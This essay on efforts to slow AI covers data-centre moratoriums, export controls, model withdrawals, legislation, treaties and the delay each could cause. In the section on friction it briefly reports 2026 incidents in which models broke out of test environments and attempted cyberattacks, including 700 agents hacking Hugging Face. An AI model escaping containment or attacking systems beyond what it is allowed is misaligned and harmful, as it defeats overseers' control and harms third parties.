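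### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents have had more success against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Each one needs land, electricity and permits, so residents can fight it at a planning meeting. They usually object to its use of water and power, and many worry about higher electricity bills.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks these fights. It put the value of American projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 more projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing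 resistance* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, Fortune (2026) reported.

These totals overstate the amount of construction that opponents prevented. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, pointed out that Data Center Watch's first report included projects held up by ordinary permitting or changes in regulation. Some companies had withdrawn a proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. The totals also combine delays with cancellations, so a large project that starts three months late can add billions of dollars to them.

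By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned data centres or passed a moratorium, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that many acted before any developer had proposed a project. Bans in places where nobody plans to build do not delay any construction.

In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed individual projects and estimated that local restrictions had delayed only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity planned in the areas they covered. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the pause ended. The October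 estimate was 2.3 GW out of 21, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in 2027, a rate of about 2.3 GW every three weeks.

SemiAnalysis sells its data, and outsiders can't easily check its model. Another firm, Sightline Climate, was much more pessimistic, estimating in February that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late (Data Center Frontier, *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputed the media reports that followed. Sightline had found only 5 GW under construction, but satellite images showed that the two largest American cloud companies alone were building more than that, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判*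 (2026).

Even if Sightline's estimate was right, much of the delay would come from power shortages and slow permitting rather than organized resistance. Individual sites can still be delayed for years. Huxiu mentions an Oracle project in New Mexico that slipped from 2026 to 2029 over permits and compliance.

### Statewide pauses

Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium, which has not passed.

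New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped issuing state environmental permits for very large ones for up to a year. The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but she used an executive order instead, according to Hughes (2026) in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The affected projects were worth $10 billion, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). In August, Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that other states were hesitant to copy her.

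Texas matters more because it is the largest American market. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres during an audit by the grid operator. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September. Officials applied the pause loosely. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes how two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott announced a moratorium. Regulators resumed reviews by 17 November, so the permit pause lasted about 57 days.

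By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). If she kept it until the legislature's regular session ends on 31 May, it would last a little over four months.

A long pause could affect the data-centre capacity added in 2028 more than that added in 2027. Barkin and colleagues calculated that builders had already started about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They expected the country to add 62.2 GW in 2028, nearly 30% of it in Texas, and builders had not started most of the 2028 capacity. Oregon has also stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

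Datacenter construction has meanwhile accelerated. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports 60 GW under construction and forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has also tried to slow AI in China while its own companies race ahead. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The original rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on the speed of data transfer between chips (600 gigabytes a second) and one on processing power. To measure processing power, regulators multiply the number of operations a second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip scored

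$$312\times 16=4{,}992$$

which was just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The government closed this gap a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model it released in December 2024.

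The controls did cause difficulty. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The controls probably explain only part of that seven-month gap, because Chinese developers were already behind American ones before October 2022 and had less money to spend on computers. The controls could explain the whole gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up. The delay would exceed seven months only if they would otherwise have taken the lead.

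Chinese developers can get around the controls by renting chips in other countries, buying Chinese chips, or buying smuggled American ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The American government has also wavered. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which is more powerful than the chips it had designed for China.

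Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale with American models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since someone else must first have trained a better model. Chip controls may therefore do more to stop China from overtaking American developers than to keep it far behind them.

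### Government holds on models

Governments have twice forced a leading company to withdraw AI models already in use. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check.

The American case involved more advanced models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had raised security concerns. The ban covered foreigners working for American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users on 13 June.

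The department relied on export controls, which Lawfare says had never been enforced to control access to an AI model. Lawyers doubted that the law allowed this. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the law normally covers transfers of technology, but the order treated merely using a model as a transfer. It was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, though Just Security reports speculation about a link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

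On 26 June the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 and, according to Tech Policy Press, also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. The public lost access for 18 days, and the partners lost Mythos 5 for about 13 days.

The order may have disrupted Anthropic's research for two weeks, since its foreign staff could not lawfully use the new models. It did not stop Anthropic from training other models, and it did not apply to competitors. However, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

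The voluntary system gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Even if every company always waited the full 30 days, the delays would not accumulate, because the companies would keep training their next models in the meantime. The public would get each model about a month later than it otherwise would.

### Bills in Congress and the EU's AI Act

In 2023 OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government later turned against regulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Congress is now considering stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

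Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. That version would have let the government suspend a model's development and overridden some new state laws, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

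The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a legal cap on the compute or capability of AI models. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, but it does not limit the size of the models companies may train either. Since August 2025 companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies.

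The Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026. In May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to postpone the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Technology companies had lobbied for more time, and their lobbying delayed the regulation rather than the technology.

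### Limits on use at work, on roads and in schools

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, mainly over pay but also over AI. Under the writers' new contract, studios could not require writers to use AI, could not treat its output as a writer's work, and had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital copy of them. Like the musicians in 1942, both unions bargained over how the technology would be used and did not try to get rid of it. Studios could still use AI, and the contracts did not apply to the companies developing it.

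Drivers' unions have had less success. The Teamsters supported California bills requiring a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. At the time, state regulators already barred such trucks from running without a driver. Aurora started driverless freight runs in Texas instead in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

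Schools can restrict AI more easily because they control their own classrooms and networks. New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. In September 2026 it announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* These districts, the two largest in the United States, can keep AI out of lessons, but many pupils can still use it at home.

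### Attacks on people and property

A few opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 police in San Francisco arrested a man accused of attacking Altman's home. The same month, someone attacked the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. Nobody was hurt in either case. Crowds also destroyed Waymo driverless taxis in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo briefly suspended service in part of Los Angeles and later expanded to more cities. None of these attacks is known to have delayed an AI model.

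### The pace of frontier AI

| Restraint | Where | Period | Longest delay it could explain by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Worldwide | 2023 | None visible |
| ChatGPT block | Italy | 2023 | About 4 weeks |
| Chip export controls | China | 2022 onwards | About 7 months on average, if China would otherwise have drawn level |
| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All users | June 2026 | 18 days |
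| Data-centre permits | New York | July 2026 onwards | Nearly 5 months |
| Data-centre permits | Texas | September–November 2026 | 57 days |

Frontier AI has not slowed since the pause letter. The research group METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4 could do tasks of about five minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours in November 2025. The length doubled about every six months, slightly faster than the seven months METR estimated for the period since 2019.

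Progress in 2026 was also fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026).

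Fast progress does not prove that resistance had no effect, since AI might have advanced even faster without it. But when computing power grows this quickly, a shortage of it causes only a short delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If opponents kept a share *s* of it from existing, the delay in months would be

$$7\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$$

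SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay 2.3 GW, about 6% of the capacity it expected American builders to finish in 2027. If the whole world had 6% less capacity, it would be about 19 days behind. A 20% shortfall would delay AI by just over two months, compared with nearly five years for the district in the invented example of threshing machines. Opponents would have to block about 91% of capacity to delay AI by two years.

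The calculation assumes that capacity keeps growing at the same rate afterwards. A restriction that slowed the growth itself would have a much larger effect. If capacity doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, it would fall another six months behind the original trend each year. A long freeze in Texas and several other large states could start to have that kind of effect in 2028, but nothing that opponents or governments did between 2023 and 2026 slowed the growth of computing capacity that much.

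## Does the historical record carry over to AI?

Past opponents won their longest delays by keeping a machine out of one trade or country while people elsewhere went on improving it. To slow frontier AI, opponents would have to hold back every developer able to build the most capable models. Some writers think nobody can do this, while others think people have given up valuable technologies more often than most histories suggest. AI also differs from looms and reactors, and some of the differences make it easier to restrain. A delay far shorter than 20 years might be long enough for safety work.

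### The case that slowing will fail

The boldest argument for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people often reach the next one independently, so an inventor who holds back barely delays it. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium.

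Parallel invention is good evidence that persuading one laboratory to stop achieves little. It is weaker evidence that a rule binding every laboratory would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray. Inventions can also take a long time to arrive. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs, who developed irrigation, currency and planned cities independently of Europe. But they had no iron tools or carts, so societies can converge in the long run and still be thousands of years apart on particular technologies.

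Barnett and colleagues also expect restraint to fail when a technology brings quick, overwhelming advantages and has no substitute. A country can give up nuclear power because it can burn gas instead, but nothing similar can replace nuclear weapons, and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They think AI is more like the weapons, because a country that refused it would fall far behind.

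They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology. They claim that nobody can forgo a transformative technology for good, and a delay of several years is compatible with that claim.

### The case that restraint is possible

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks people treat any economic incentive as if it were irresistible. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Her best example is human reproduction, where hardly anyone has tried cloning or gene editing, even though no treaty coordinated this restraint and a country might have gained from going ahead.

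Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. This reply is strong because a cloned child needs about twenty years to grow up, while a company can start selling a new AI model within weeks of finishing it.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, writes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, and Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those they didn't. But the leading powers all kept their nuclear weapons, and many of the states that stopped had an ally to protect them. Restraint limited the number of nuclear states,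 but delaying frontier AI would require the leaders to hold back.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but he says that many need further analysis, and some will probably have to be dropped. He includes the Tokugawa restrictions on guns, whose effect historians now doubt. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, although the batteries of the time were poor. In another of his cases, English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, so the delay involved no resistance.

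Maas writes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development without profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features only weakly, if at all.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test, looking for cases where someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Besides nuclear power, the project studied trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The project estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have nevertheless prevented most research on it.

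The main lessons AI Impacts draws are that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. But the taboo on geoengineering research was fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has many researchers who have built careers on it.

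The biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker could not collect most of the value of ending a pandemic a month sooner. AI companies can charge for what they build, so the same norms would have to overcome a stronger incentive.

Luke Drago, who runs another AI start-up, takes a middle position in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects Mechanize's determinism and argues that people can steer development towards some kinds of AI and away from others. Steering may be easier than stopping development, because a developer who gives up one product can still profit from another.

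### Friction may slow AI anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see less need to slow AI's development because they expect friction to slow its effects. *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by organizations. Faster research speeds up only the first. In their newsletter of the same name, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. American factories were also slow to take advantage of electric motors.

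Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. According to *AI: A Normal Technology?*, executives in another survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, and their firms had seen little change so far.

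Other figures from the same sources suggest faster adoption. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% already used AI. The share of finance firms investing in it rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. ChatGPT had been available for about three years when the Census Bureau did its survey. By contrast, electricity supplied under 5% of American factory power 17 years after Edison opened his first New York station. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did.

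Even strong friction delays the use of AI rather than the development of frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that use is what matters, because risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The incidents of 2026 count against that. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes models that broke out of test environments and attempted cyberattacks before they were released to any customer. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

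### Chips, data centres and software

Village joiners around Basel could build a ribbon loom, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments that controlled these two companies' sales could limit the supply of computing power almost everywhere, as American export controls already try to do in China. The closest precedent is the control of enriched uranium, which governments have used to restrict nuclear weapons.

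The largest data centres are also easy to find, because they cover large sites and use as much electricity as a city. It is harder to tell what they are being used for. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas neighbours can recognize a half-built nuclear plant.

Software is much harder to control than either. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them at almost no cost, and a developer who has published them can't take them back. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. A ban on using existing models would face the same problem, but a cap on training larger ones would not, because copying a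 model does not improve it.

### Military value and shared danger

Governments expect AI to matter in war. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the US National Security Strategy, which says AI "will decide the future of military power". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. But he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

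Unlike most machines, advanced AI might also destroy the people who build it. Grace uses a simple game to show why this could weaken the incentive to race. In an ordinary arms race, each of two sides can pay 1 to build a weapon, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace adds a chance that building AI causes a disaster that costs each side 10. If that chance is 50%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with side A's first:

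| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. More generally, if *p* is the chance of disaster and *L* the loss from it, building alone is worthwhile only if

$$9(1-p)-(L+1)p>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{9}{10+L}$$

With Grace's loss of 10 for extinction, building alone makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 45%. If extinction is ten times worse, that limit falls to about 8%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, so modest changes in these made-up payoffs determine whether building alone makes sense.

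The answer changes if the other side is going to build anyway. Assuming a second builder adds no danger, holding back no longer prevents the disaster, so building is better unless the chance of disaster is above 90%, however large the loss. A government that expects its rival to continue therefore won't stop out of fear alone. It also needs good evidence that its rival has stopped. The biologists of the 1974 moratorium, a small group who shared materials and funders, could trust each other more easily.

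### AI that speeds up AI research

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but until recently people did most of the inventing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slowing this process, known as recursive self-improvement, before it outpaces people's ability to understand and control the models.

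Recursive self-improvement makes resistance harder because opponents have less time to organize and a developer loses more by giving up a lead of a few months. But it also gives regulators a new target, since a handful of companies do this research on their own computers and a law could require them to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Nineteenth-century governments had no comparable way to slow the improvement of steam engines.

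### A pause by one leader

How much a pause delays the frontier depends on who keeps going. Suppose the leading developer pauses for *P* months and its closest unrestrained rival is *g* months behind. The rival reaches the leader's old level after *g* months and then continues at the normal pace, so the frontier delay is whichever number is smaller:

$$D=\min(P,\,g)$$

If the leader pauses for 24 months and the rival is 6 months behind, the pause delays the frontier by 6 months and leaves the leader 18 months behind the rival.

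If the rival joins the pause, *g* becomes the gap to the nearest developer outside the agreement. A third developer 15 months behind would limit the delay to 15 months. The delay reaches the full 24 months only if everyone less than 24 months behind takes part. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, which implies that a long pause by all American developers would delay the frontier by about seven months. A pause by a single American company would probably achieve much less, because its domestic competitors are closer.

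The formula assumes that the pause does not change the rival's speed. If the rival relied on distilling the leader's models and could advance only half as fast without new ones, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the frontier would be delayed by 12 months. If the leader's investors and researchers moved to the rival, the delay would be less than 6 months. Chips could also pile up unused during the pause, which would let the leader catch up faster afterwards.

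### A cap on computing power

A cap on computing power would weaken over time even if everyone obeyed it, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Suppose a model needs *k* times as much computing power as the cap allows, and efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. Developers can train an equally good model within the cap after

$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln a}$$

years. If efficiency triples every year, they make up a 100-fold shortfall in ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

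Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. That is slightly slower than tripling every year:

| Computing power needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Time to make up a 100-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
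| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| 3.6 months (invented) | 10 times | 2.0 years |

Epoch's data came from models released up to 2023, before AI did much of the research, so the current rate may be higher. The last row shows what a tenfold yearly gain would mean. But a cap might slow the gains, because researchers test new methods on large models and some methods work well only at that scale. The calculation also assumes nobody cheats.

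These figures understate the delay to more advanced models, since computing power would have kept growing without the cap. Suppose it would have grown fourfold a year while efficiency tripled. Together, these gains would take developers without a cap to 12 times today's level in one year. If today's best model needs 100 times the computing power the cap allows, developers under the cap would take ln 1,200 / ln 3, or about 6.5 years, to reach the same level, a delay of about 5.5 years. The delay would be longer for more advanced models. To keep a model of today's standard permanently out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to offset efficiency gains.

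### Treaties and speed limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, tried to close both loopholes in a draft treaty it published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, so the nearest rival would be inside it. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's rules on the riskiest models. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

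MIRI would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, which would in principle address the efficiency problem. This ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on paper. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

China may have little reason to sign an agreement that limits automated AI research. LawAI argues that better algorithms are China's best hope of catching up while the United States restricts its supply of chips, so such a limit would keep China in second place. LawAI proposes that the United States give China equal access to chips if both countries slow down. The precedent is the Cold War arms treaties, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal arsenals. Those treaties were easier to verify,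 however, because they limited missiles and bombers that satellites could count. Another risk of the proposal is that China would still have the chips if it later broke the deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but not halting it. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He proposes a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and put independent evaluators inside each company. He also wants to keep the export controls that LawAI would trade away.

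Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait between training each new leading model and using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. If six more generations separated today's models from dangerous ones, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days, or to between 12 and 18 months under the proposed law. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

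The agreement that American companies have signed does not limit how fast they develop AI. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

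### What delay costs and how long it must last

Opponents of slowing AI mainly argue that earlier progress could save lives. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that extend billions of lives. Amodei favours slowing down, but he also feels the harm of delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Counting lost income would raise that threshold, and counting future generations would lower it. The main disagreement is about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It could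 increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

A delay much shorter than 20 years can be useful for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use the time to make models safer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. On this view, a short delay just before dangerous models arrive would help more than a long one earlier.

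Treaties take too long to negotiate for that timetable. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. A treaty on AI would need inspectors and ways to verify how chips are used before any pause began, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may have no way to pause together.
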